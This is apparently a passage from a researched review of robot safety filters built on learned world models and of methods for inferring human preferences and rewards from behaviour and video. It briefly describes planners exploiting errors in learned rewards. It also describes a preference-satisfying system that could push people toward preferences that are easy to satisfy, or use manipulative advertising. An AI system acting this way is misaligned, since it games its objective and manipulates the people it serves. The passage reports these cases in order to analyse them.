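In all these systems, people decide which of the world model's predicted outcomes count as failures. In one, a red block counted as fallen once it was within one radian (about 57 degrees) of the ground. In another, a rice spill counted as a failure only above five grains. These thresholds are preferences, and another household might set them differently. A yes-or-no label also leaves out how bad a failure is, so one dropped Skittle can get the same label as an emptied bag.

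Labelling takes work, and Nakamura and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could do it. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested eleven of these models on 500 images, half of which showed a robot disturbing an object it was supposed to avoid. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 95% of the safe scenes but only 56% of the failures. Another model caught 86% of the failures but rejected 64% of the safe scenes. Newer models may do better, but a filter trained on labels like these would learn the labelling mistakes as part of what counts as harm.

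People can also specify a failure while the robot is in use. In *AnySafe* (2025), Agrawal, Seo and colleagues let the user supply a picture of the unwanted result, and the filter blocks states whose representations are too similar to the picture's. Their robot swept chocolates across a table, and a region that was off limits in one task could be the collection area in the next.

Raw similarity was a poor guide here, as it was for goal images. In a driving simulation, a filter that used it judged 48% of unsafe states to be safe. This fell to 8% after the team trained an extra network to make similarity follow the car's position, which was what they cared about. They also had to decide how close was too close. The car's closest approach averaged 0.38 metres when their labels counted positions within 0.3 metres of each other as the same, and 0.57 metres when they used 0.5 metres instead. The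 method is limited to images like those the world model saw in training.

A stricter threshold makes the robot refuse harmless actions more often. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball past walls and a block. They compared a filter that reads the planner's own representation with one that has a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

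| Share of hazards the filter may miss | Safe actions refused, planner's representation | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% |

A better encoder improves the terms of this trade, but someone still has to pick a row.

### Harms that get past the filter

The Skittles filter learned only about spills, so it would let the arm crush the bag or hold it over a candle as long as the sweets stayed inside. Seo and colleagues' version can catch some harms that nobody labelled, because dangerous scenes are often unfamiliar. In one driving test, a version trained only on safe trips distinguished safe states from unsafe ones with 94% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group). But some harms look ordinary. Taking a mug that someone is still drinking from resembles the other pick-ups in the recordings. The predictions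 are familiar and correct, and no label marks the outcome as bad, so the filter misgeneralizes and lets the robot take the mug, though it still prevents spills.

A hazard can also be missing from the representation. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and anything above 72°C was labelled a failure. A filter with both an ordinary and a thermal camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials. A readout of the ordinary camera's images had classified 87% of moments correctly, but its balanced accuracy was only 63%.

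The researchers then trained a model to predict both ordinary and thermal images from ordinary images alone. Its filter lifted the pan every time, though often earlier than necessary. The thermal camera was needed only during training, but someone still had to know that temperature mattered to include it.

In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The model could detect a spill once it had happened, but the camera could not show whether the bottle contained rice. The model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. The researchers then lowered the threshold until the filter let only about 14% of full bottles spill. But this also restricted the robot when the bottle was empty. It made the harmless pouring movement in just 18% of those trials, compared with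 60% when it also had a touch sensor.

An encoder may leave out a hazard even when it is in plain view of the camera. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter on the planner's representation classified both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs. The encoder had learned to predict what happens next and had left out the block. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs the filter could distinguish to only 10%, compared with 86% for a filter using the separate encoder. With the separate encoder, the planner reached 72% of its reachable goals, as many as with no filter, and the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. With a filter on its own representation, the planner had even fewer collisions but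 reached only 39% of the goals.

Disagreement within an ensemble does not reveal every bad prediction either. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, put a slippery patch in a driving simulation, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's members went on agreeing with one another, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. It then looks at every representation within a distance $q$ of the next prediction $\hat z$ and uses the worst value it finds:

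$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|_2\le q}V(z)$$

The distance $q$ grows when recent predictions have been wrong, up to a fixed maximum. The team tested the filter in 480 runs on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When camera images were delayed, the filter prevented many misses, twice as many as the best of three earlier filters. Under ordinary conditions, all four filters worked well.

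This filter mostly detects a mistake after the model has made it. That is soon enough if the car starts to slide well before the obstacle, but not if acting on the first wrong prediction breaks the mug. Nakamura and colleagues' study shows how little time there can be. Their filter for Skittles bags worked on bags of other colours, but M&M's bags are stiffer. With one of them, the filter intervened before the spill but could not prevent it.

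### What does a guarantee cover?

Classical reachability analysis proves that a robot starting in a safe state can stay safe forever, provided the equations of motion, the set of failures and the value function $V$ are all exact. A latent safety filter replaces all three with learned networks. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfect solution would only assure people that the robot will try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world", and that their working system has no formal assurances.

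A statistical method called conformal calibration can still provide a weaker guarantee. Mootz and colleagues took 598 hazardous actions held out of training, used the filter to score how dangerous each one looked, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. If new hazardous actions come from the same source, the filter has at most a 2% chance of accepting one. This guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, because a bad classifier only makes the filter refuse more safe actions.

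The 2% limit is an average over all hazards. The filter on the planner's representation met it, accepting 1.8% of collisions overall, but it accepted 15.3% of collisions with the block. Collisions with the walls were far more common and brought the average down. A household robot's filter could likewise meet its overall limit by preventing most dropped spoons, yet still allow too many injuries to children's fingers.

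The proof also assumes that hazards in use resemble those in the calibration set, which came from random actions. A planner's search may steer it towards actions the filter misjudges, but Mootz and colleagues leave planner-chosen actions to future work. The risk of a miss also grows with the number of hazardous actions proposed. If a robot proposes ten in a day and the filter misses each with an independent probability of 2%, the chance that at least one gets through is about 18%.

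Other guarantees in this field limit specific kinds of error rather than ensure safety. Seo and colleagues' calibration limits false alarms, in which the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the real state falls outside the region their filter checks. With the settings from their simulated arm, the theorem allows this in up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, and the limit holds with only 95% probability. Cao and Bansal say that their method offers no formal safety guarantee.

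All of these proofs take the labels as given. A filter can meet its guarantee about spills and still let the robot scratch the table every day, even if the family cares more about scratches than about a few dropped sweets.

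## How much about people's preferences can be inferred from watching them?

A family that minds scratches more than spilled sweets will probably show it in their behaviour, even if they never write it down. They use coasters, lift chairs instead of dragging them, and wince when a guest drops keys on the table. Video of people contains a lot of this kind of evidence, and a system that could turn it into a reward would need far fewer hand-made labels. But a camera records only behaviour, which depends on what people believe and how well they choose as well as on what they want.

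### Forecasting the next action

Networks trained on video can already forecast some of what people do. Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on Epic-Kitchens-100, a set of cooking videos. They trained a readout network on the model's features to name the action that would start in one second, such as opening a drawer. It reached a recall-at-5 of 39.7, which means roughly that its five best guesses included the right action 40% of the time. This was 44% better than the previous best model's score, which works out to about 28.

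Suppose the readout correctly forecasts that a cook will open the fridge. The cook may want milk for a sauce, be putting leftovers away, or be checking for eggs. The forecast is right in all three cases, so its accuracy does not show which purpose the cook has. The purpose matters when circumstances change. If the milk has run out, a robot has a reason to offer cream only if it has information about the sauce as well as the forecast.

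### Tests borrowed from infant research

If a cook is making a sauce, a model that tracks the sauce would predict the cook's next ten actions better than one that has learned only habits, so training on prediction could in principle teach a network about purposes. Psychologists know how to test for this because they study babies, who, like the network, can't explain what they think someone is trying to do.

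Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned such tests into short animations that suit both infants and networks. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, then compared 11-month-olds with three neural networks. In one task, a shape moves eight times to the same one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. If the shape's goal was the object, it should follow that object to its new place. If its goal was the place, it should return there and reach the other object. Infants looked longer when the shape went to the other object, which suggests that they had expected it to follow the original one. One network predicted a return to the old place. The other two, including one that predicted whole video frames, favoured neither outcome.

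The networks did better on efficiency. When a shape had always taken the shortest route around obstacles, they predicted even more strongly than the infants that it would go straight to its object once the obstacles were gone. Across all six tasks, though, a hypothetical model that was never surprised would have matched the infants more closely than any of the three networks did.

This is weak evidence about V-JEPA 2. The networks were small and had trained only on thousands of the benchmark's own animations. The infants showed the expected effect on just two of the six tasks, and the result for goals was statistically marginal (p = 0.049 in the larger experiment). Hein and Diepold's later model, described in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, used a video transformer and came closer to the infants' pattern but still made errors. *Concepts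 Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes work from 2024 that again found neural networks limited at recognising goals.

Large video generators do better on a looser test. In *SVBench*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave eight of them short descriptions of scenes based on classic psychology experiments, leaving out the outcome. In one scene, a woman keeps reaching for a pen under a table but can't get it, and a boy watches nearby. A good video shows the boy helping. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, judged every video on five yes-or-no questions. OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro scored 79.6% overall and Google's Veo 3.1 scored 72.4%, while the weakest model scored 27.6%. Both leaders scored 85% on choosing the right tool for a goal, but only 62.2% and 48.9% on helping scenes like the one with the pen.

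Those scores probably overstate the generators' abilities. Two of the five questions cover only visual stability and faithfulness to the description, and human raters were stricter than Gemini about the social logic. The main test also leaves out experiments on false beliefs, which don't fit into clips of five to ten seconds. A generator may also show the boy helping simply because scenes like this usually end that way.

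A viewer can also recognise someone's current goal without being able to tell what they would prefer from a larger set of options. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* reports that babies expected an agent to keep pursuing an object even after new objects appeared, when the babies had no information about how much the agent liked the new ones. A robot that makes choices on someone's behalf needs to know how that person ranks the options.

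### From behaviour back to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain people's behaviour. This is the reverse of planning, which works out behaviour from a reward. The inference requires a model of how people choose. If the model assumed that people always pick the best option, a single mistake would distort the inference, so most methods allow for mistakes.

The maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, is the most common way to do this. For a single choice, it gives option $a$ the probability

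$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta R(b)}}$$

where $R(a)$ is the option's reward to the person, the sum runs over all the options $b$, and $\beta$ is the person's rationality. At $\beta=0$ people choose at random, and at high values they nearly always choose the best option. When an action has later consequences, the rewards expected from those count too. Entropy is a measure of unpredictability, and the model takes its name from the assumption that people are as unpredictable as their observed results allow.

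Engineers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as minutes spent or plates broken. Software simulates people with some set of weights and compares their behavior with that of real people. If real cooks break 0.01 plates per meal and the simulated cooks break 0.2, the software lowers the weight on broken plates and repeats the simulation until the averages match. The method can only find preferences about features the engineers included.

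### What 73% can mean

Suppose someone eats biscuits (A) instead of fruit (B) on 73 evenings out of 100. Under the maximum-entropy model, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=e^{\beta(R_A-R_B)}$$

The observed ratio is 73/27, or about 2.7, so $\beta(R_A-R_B)$ is about 1. The evenings fix only this product.

| The person | Rationality $\beta$ | Reward difference $R_A-R_B$ |
|---|---|---|
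| Likes biscuits clearly better, chooses somewhat erratically | 1 | 1 |
| Likes biscuits slightly better, chooses very consistently | 10 | 0.1 |
| Likes fruit better, systematically chooses wrong | −1 | −1 |

All three people eat biscuits on 73% of evenings, so filming another thousand evenings would not separate them.

Confusing the people in the top two rows is often harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that a wrong value for $\beta$ on its own leaves the inferred ranking of behaviour intact, because it only rescales the reward. The scale matters when a planner weighs the reward against something else. If fetching biscuits takes an extra trip with a penalty of 0.5, the robot should make the trip for a reward difference of 1 but not for one of 0.1. The person in the bottom row has the reverse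 ranking. They reach for the biscuits and then wish they hadn't, so a robot that keeps the biscuit tin full acts against their preferences.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Researchers have known since Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper that many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes no option better than another. Early methods therefore chose the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

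Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that preferences are even harder to infer when people make mistakes. They imagine a system that can already predict exactly what a person will do in every situation, which is the best a model trained on video could achieve. Inferring the person's preferences then means splitting the behaviour $\pi$ into a reward $R$ and a decision procedure $p$ that turns rewards into behaviour, so that $p(R)=\pi$. For any reward, some decision procedure gives the observed behaviour. For example, the biscuit eater's behaviour is consistent with wanting to flood the kitchen and being extremely bad at choosing actions that would do so.

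The natural response is to pick the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the decision procedure together. By that measure, the following absurd explanations are among the best:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- At each moment, the person wants to do exactly what they are doing.
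- At each moment, the person wants to do anything except what they are doing, and always picks the worst action.

Each program is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation has to add details about human error, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why it changes this more for chocolate than for wine. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the reversed reward either. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the decision procedure in a sensible explanation produces another that predicts the same behaviour and is almost the same length.

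Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes that explanations are written in a reasonable programming language, because an odd one could make any explanation short. Their claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, though they support it well. Without further assumptions, whatever a robot does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits the evidence.

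A robot that acts on inferred rewards can also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. If a robot gets a higher score for satisfying people's preferences, the best plan it can find may be to push them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

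### Slightly wrong models of behaviour

Engineers could assume that people are roughly rational, but this would never be exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) began to work out which departures from the assumed model are harmless. Their 2024 paper measures the resulting error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, where the true and inferred rewards rank all behaviour the same way, to 1, where they rank it in opposite ways.

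They found that any error in the discount, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which they consider very large. An invented example shows how. Suppose the inferred reward includes a bonus of 990 for entering the kitchen and a charge of 10 for each later second spent there. For someone who stays and whose discount is 0.99 per second, the total is

$$990-10\,(0.99+0.99^2+\dots)=990-990=0$$

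The bonus and the charge cancel, so an observer can't detect either from this person's behaviour. With a discount of 0.98, the charges add up to only 490, and entering the kitchen looks worth 500 points. A similar result holds for errors about how the world responds to actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that both results should apply to most models of behaviour.

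Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If someone picks A over B 50.1% of the time but the data show 49.9%, the inferred preference reverses. That may matter little if the person is nearly indifferent, but it matters a lot if they strongly prefer A but choose almost at random.

These worst-case theorems show that badly wrong rewards can fit the data, not that a particular method will choose one. An engineer could forbid large hidden bonuses, and Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards in this way. But the restricted set must still contain the true reward, and behaviour alone can't confirm that it does.

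### What can narrow it down?

Watching someone in varied situations makes their preferences easier to infer. If the person walks to the cellar for biscuits when there is fruit on the table, a difference of 0.1 becomes hard to believe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that, if people always choose perfectly, watching them in a complete enough range of environments determines everything about their reward except its scale and starting point. When people make errors, some ambiguity remains even across varied situations, because a bad habit could also explain the trip to the cellar.

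Researchers can also build known biases into the model of behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a method that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together, tested on small grid worlds. Suppose the biscuit eater never puts biscuits on the shopping list but eats them whenever they are in the house. Using a model that includes a bias towards immediate pleasure, researchers could infer that this person prefers fruit. Even then, a few actions often fit several sets of preferences. Someone must also decide that the shopping list shows the real preference and that eating the biscuits is a lapse. An engineer who thinks people are too strict with themselves when they shop could decide the opposite.

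Armstrong and Mindermann place most hope in assumptions of this kind. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Some of these assumptions appear very early. *Dangerous Ground* reports that infants of 12 to 15 months expect others to avoid danger, and consider a goal more valuable if someone risks a fall to reach it. Engineers could build such assumptions into a machine, but nobody has a full list.

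People also disagree about how to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Whoever chooses the assumptions used to interpret behaviour therefore influences which preferences the system finds. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) object to inferring values from behaviour at all. They examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. They warn that this can reduce complex ideas rooted in a culture to binary choices.

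Video may contain traces of the shared assumptions. People swear when they drop a plate and apologise when they take the wrong coat, and a classifier could learn to treat such reactions as signs of a mistake. The engineer who trained it would be assuming that the reactions are better evidence of what people want than the actions that preceded them.

### What the camera leaves out

The theorems assume complete knowledge of a person's behaviour, but video provides much less. Inverse reinforcement learning normally works from a record of situations and actions, while a video contains only images. Stojnić and colleagues could not use it on their animations because recent versions require trying out actions in the environment. Methods that explicitly model beliefs and goals would first have needed a list of the agents and objects in each scene.

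Video also doesn't show what people believe, so the same action can fit opposite preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house and Bob can beat her only with four tens. The odds favour Alice, but Bob is betting very confidently, and she stays in the hand. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two rewards are exact opposites, and she acts rationally under both. Seeing her play when she knew Bob's cards would help, but a collection of video may not include such a hand.

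A video rarely shows which options someone turned down, or whether they had any. Suppose a person is filmed eating biscuits on 73 of 100 evenings and fruit on the other 27, but the fruit bowl, just out of shot, was empty on 60 of those evenings. The person then had a choice on only 40 evenings, and chose fruit on 27 of them, about two thirds. Counting only those 40 evenings, the apparent preference for biscuits becomes a preference for fruit. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, which found that wrong assumptions about the available options can in some cases be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

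People also choose what to film. Suppose they cook an elaborate dinner on one evening in 20 and film half of those dinners, but film only one in 100 ordinary ones. Over 2,000 evenings, that gives 50 videos of elaborate dinners and 19 of ordinary ones. Elaborate dinners make up 5% of the meals but 72% of the videos, so a method that treated the videos as typical would infer a strong taste for them. Tutorials, which make up the largest share of V-JEPA 2's training samples, can also mislead. Presenters chop slowly and tilt the pan towards the camera so that viewers can see, not because they like to cook that way.

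Some practical methods avoid part of this problem by learning from videos of a task that someone has already named. Even a complete record of what people do would not be enough to determine what they think they should do.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

A robot can also find evidence of preferences without footage of people. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people have already arranged the places where robots will work. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people have probably been walking around it on purpose, so the robot should too.

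The method of Shah and colleagues needs only the present state of the room, $s_0$. For each possible reward, with weights $\theta$, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to this state:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{histories}}p(\text{history},\,s_0\mid\theta)$$

It then looks for the weights that make the present state most likely, assuming Alice, who lives there, follows a maximum-entropy model.

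Suppose Alice walks past a vase in a narrow hallway every day. If she didn't care about it, she would have a 5% chance of breaking it each day, and its chance of surviving 60 days would be $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. If she is careful, it almost certainly survives. An intact vase is therefore about 20 times as likely if she cares. In a room that nobody enters, the vase would survive either way, so we couldn't infer from it whether she cares.

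Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds against three robots: one that only follows its instruction, one penalized for changing anything, and one penalized for making states harder to reach.

| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
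| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without an instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train powered without an instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with a penalty for change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple test, the robot that inferred preferences had no instructions. It found two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. In the battery test, it did the right thing partly for a wrong reason. One of the two batteries was gone and the train was running, so it inferred that Alice wanted the train running but also, wrongly, that she disliked batteries.

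The failure with the distant vase matches the arithmetic above, since Alice would never have gone near it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it also considered histories in which she passed the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase.

These grid worlds are far simpler than a home. The researchers supplied the rules of each world and the list of features by hand. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced both with learned networks that simulate human actions backwards in time. Given a single state, their method reproduced a specific skill in simulated robots. A model trained on video might supply the same kind of knowledge about homes, such as how a newspaper comes to lie open on a table. A robot that could infer someone had recently unfolded the newspaper would have a reason not to refold it to match an old photograph.

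A room also shows what people have not got round to doing. In the apple test, the method performed worse when it assumed that Alice had been there much longer than she had, because someone who collects only two apples in 100 steps would seem not to want them very much. By the same reasoning, a sink full of dishes suggests that the family doesn't mind dirty dishes, but they may just be tired.

Inferred preferences tend to favour leaving things as they are, so they can conflict with an instruction, which usually asks for a change. Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to the reward for following the instruction, with a weight they tuned. They suggest it may be better for the robot to tell Alice about the conflict and ask what she wants.

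## Can a reward be learned from videos of people doing tasks?

Alice can't answer questions about every task in her home, so engineers would like a robot to learn ordinary tasks before it arrives. They can use clips that someone has labelled with a task, such as "open microwave", and assume that the person in each clip does that task well. A person's behaviour can fit many different rewards, but the label rules out many of them, so the network only has to learn what doing the task looks like. Many of these methods produce a progress reward, which estimates how much of the task is complete in each frame and rewards the robot for getting further.

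### Early methods

People and robots have different bodies, so copying movements often fails. To put five pens in a cup, a hand scoops them all up, while a gripper may have to move them one at a time. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, trained an encoder to match the stages of a task across such videos. Training takes a frame from one video, finds its closest match in a second video, and then finds that frame's closest match back in the first. The error is the gap in time between the frame where the search started and the frame where it ended. The reward for a state $s$ is then

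$$r(s)=-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s)-g\|^2$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder, $g$ is the average representation of the last frames of all the videos, and $\kappa$ sets the scale. In a simple sweeping game with four differently shaped agents, a reward learned from three of them taught the fourth better than earlier learned rewards did.

*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, a method that trains an encoder on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video of everyday activities. The encoder learns to make the distance between a frame and a later frame reflect how many steps separate them. The robot is given a goal image, and its reward for each step is how much the distance to that image shrinks. In a simulated kitchen, a planner using VIP succeeded in up to 44% of trials, and more search helped.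 With rewards from other encoders, more search often made results worse because the planner exploited errors in those rewards.

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, did not estimate progress at all. Their method, VIPER, trains a video generator on expert videos and rewards the robot for whatever the generator finds likely:

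$$r_t=\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})+\beta\,r_t^{\text{explore}}$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ are the frames so far, and the second term rewards exploring. Without that term, behaviour collapsed. Across 28 simulated tasks in three groups, agents trained this way performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, and in one group they did better. The expert videos came from software with access to the true state of the simulation, and no such access is available for a real setting such as a kitchen.

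### TimeRewarder

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network $F$ on pairs of frames from the same video. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames, the correct answer is

$$d_{uv}=\frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

In a video of 101 frames, going from frame 30 to frame 50 counts as 0.2, and going from frame 50 to frame 30 counts as −0.2. The reversed pairs are there because successful demonstrations contain few examples of losing ground. Training draws close pairs more often than distant ones, since the robot's reward depends on small steps. When the robot practises, its reward is

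$$r_t=F(o_t,o_{t+1})+\alpha\cdot\text{success}(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the current camera image, the success signal is 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a weight.

The team tested TimeRewarder on ten tasks from Meta-World, a simulator in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and drops a ball into a basket. For each task, the network trained on 100 videos of a scripted robot. After 200,000 steps of practice, the arm succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten tasks. On nine tasks, it also learned faster and reached a higher final success rate than with any other method that learns its reward from video. Those methods included VIP, two other progress rewards, and three that compare the robot's behaviour with the demonstrations directly. TimeRewarder also beat Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine tasks. The team thinks this is because the hand-written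 reward gives too little guidance before the arm touches anything.

Without the reversed pairs, success dropped sharply on the basketball task and on a task that involves picking up a stick, because the network scored failed grasps as partial successes.

Human video played a smaller part. For three tasks, the team trained the network on 20 videos of people and one video of the simulated robot. Training on either source alone led to low success rates, while training on both led to much higher ones. Videos of people can therefore add a lot to a small amount of robot data, but in these tests they did not replace it.

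The results also depended on the success signal. When Liu and colleagues removed it from the Meta-World tests, the arm learned to do parts of the tasks but never completed one in the same 200,000 steps. They report strong results from learned rewards alone on one cube-pushing task in another simulator. The reward model in a later paper, *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (October 2026), still needs a success signal during practice, so a person or another system has to judge whether a task, such as opening a drawer, is complete.

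*RynnValue* (2026) scales temporal distance up to a general-purpose model for robots. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) uses the order of steps in recordings without rewards to train a cost function for planning with the LeWM world model, replacing the plain distance between representations. It did at least as well as LeWM in every environment tested. Singh's estimate of the number of steps between two frames served the same purpose in the TwoRoom maze.

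### Following the objects instead of the clock

At home, people hesitate, answer the phone, or do two things at once. If the value of a frame is the time left until the end of the clip, one pause lowers the value of every frame before it. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, avoid this by predicting only the next movement of the objects. Their method works as follows:

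1. Software collects clips from Ego4D and Epic-Kitchens whose labels match the task.
2. Existing networks find the relevant objects, such as the microwave, and track a grid of points through each clip. The software subtracts the average movement of the background, because the camera is on someone's head.
3. A new network learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame. Its inputs are the current frame, the points' positions and the share of the task time that has passed.
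4. When the robot attempts the task, the software tracks points on the same kinds of object and compares their movement with the prediction.

The reward for a step is

$$r_t=\sum_{p}\max\left(\frac{\Delta p^{\text{pred}}\cdot\Delta p^{\text{obs}}}{\|\Delta p^{\text{pred}}\|\,\|\Delta p^{\text{obs}}\|},\,0\right)$$

where $\Delta p^{\text{pred}}$ and $\Delta p^{\text{obs}}$ are the predicted and observed movements of point $p$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. A point that moves in the predicted direction earns 1, a point that is 45 degrees off earns 0.71, and a point that moves backwards earns 0. The robot then learns the long-term value of its actions from its own attempts.

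In a simulated kitchen, this reward worked about as well as VIP for teaching a robot to open a cabinet and clearly better for teaching it to open a microwave. Verghese and Atkeson then tested the reward on a real robot arm. The arm started with a policy trained on ten demonstrations and practised each task 100 times, which took 60 to 90 minutes.

| Task | Starting policy | After practice, motion reward | After practice, VIP reward |
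|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45% | 77% | 23% |
| Fold cloth | 45% | 73% | 8% |
| Wipe counter | 40% | 57% | 22% |

Practising with VIP's reward made the robot worse than it was at the start. Each figure after practice is an average of three training runs, which varied widely. On the microwave task, the standard deviation was 21 points for the motion reward and 32 for VIP. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because its network trains on one named task, while VIP uses a single network for any goal image. TimeRewarder also beat VIP, but in different tests, so it is unclear which of the two newer methods is better.

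### When time is not progress

Rewards based on temporal distance use time to measure progress. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that, by this measure, a slow but correct attempt is further from completion than a fast one in the same state of the task. If everyone works at a fairly steady pace, this may only make the estimates less precise, but it causes more trouble when a task goes back and forth.

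Liu and colleagues describe a robot that reaches for a drawer, puts something in it and withdraws its hand. The hand passes the same spot on the way in and on the way out, and the two images look identical. The first is four steps from the end and the second is one step from it, so a network that estimates the number of steps left from single images predicts the average, 2.5, for both. The last column below shows what the robot would earn if its reward were the amount by which the estimate falls.

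| Frame | Steps really left | Estimated steps left | Reward for getting there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | – |
| Hand at drawer, going in | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Working at the drawer | 3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Still working | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hand at drawer, coming out | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The rewards for the three steps that accomplish the task add up to zero. The team suggests giving the network a window of recent frames so that it can tell whether the hand is moving in or out. Wiping a counter or stirring a pot would need a long window, because the hand passes the same spot dozens of times.

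Elapsed time is also a poor measure of progress when the demonstrator makes a mistake. Suppose someone in a 10-second video drops a bottle at second 4 and picks it up at second 7. Progress measured by time rises from 0.4 to 0.7 while the bottle is on the floor, so the network learns to treat dropping the bottle as progress.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark released in October 2026. It contains 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours in total, of a two-armed robot turning parcels over or scanning and storing medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and the frames where something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a drop. Mistakes occur in 263 recordings, including 84 that the team classes as expert demonstrations.

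The benchmark's target rises steadily within each stage and falls during a mistake. If progress is $v$ when a mistake of $L$ frames begins, and was rising by $\alpha$ per frame, it falls by

$$\beta=\min\left(\alpha,\frac{v}{L}\right)$$

per frame. Take the dropped bottle, treat the whole video as one stage and assume ten frames a second. Progress was rising by 0.01 per frame, and the mistake lasts 30 frames, so the target falls from 0.4 to 0.1 by second 7 and then climbs to 1 in the last 3 seconds. The clock would have put second 7 at 0.7.

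Earlier methods created examples of lost progress by playing successful videos backwards. Wang and colleagues object that this can produce physically impossible scenes and may not resemble real mistakes. For example, a reversed video of someone picking up a bottle shows a hand neatly putting it back, not the bottle being dropped and rolling away. TimeRewarder's reversed pairs have a similar limitation because they contain only frames from successful attempts.

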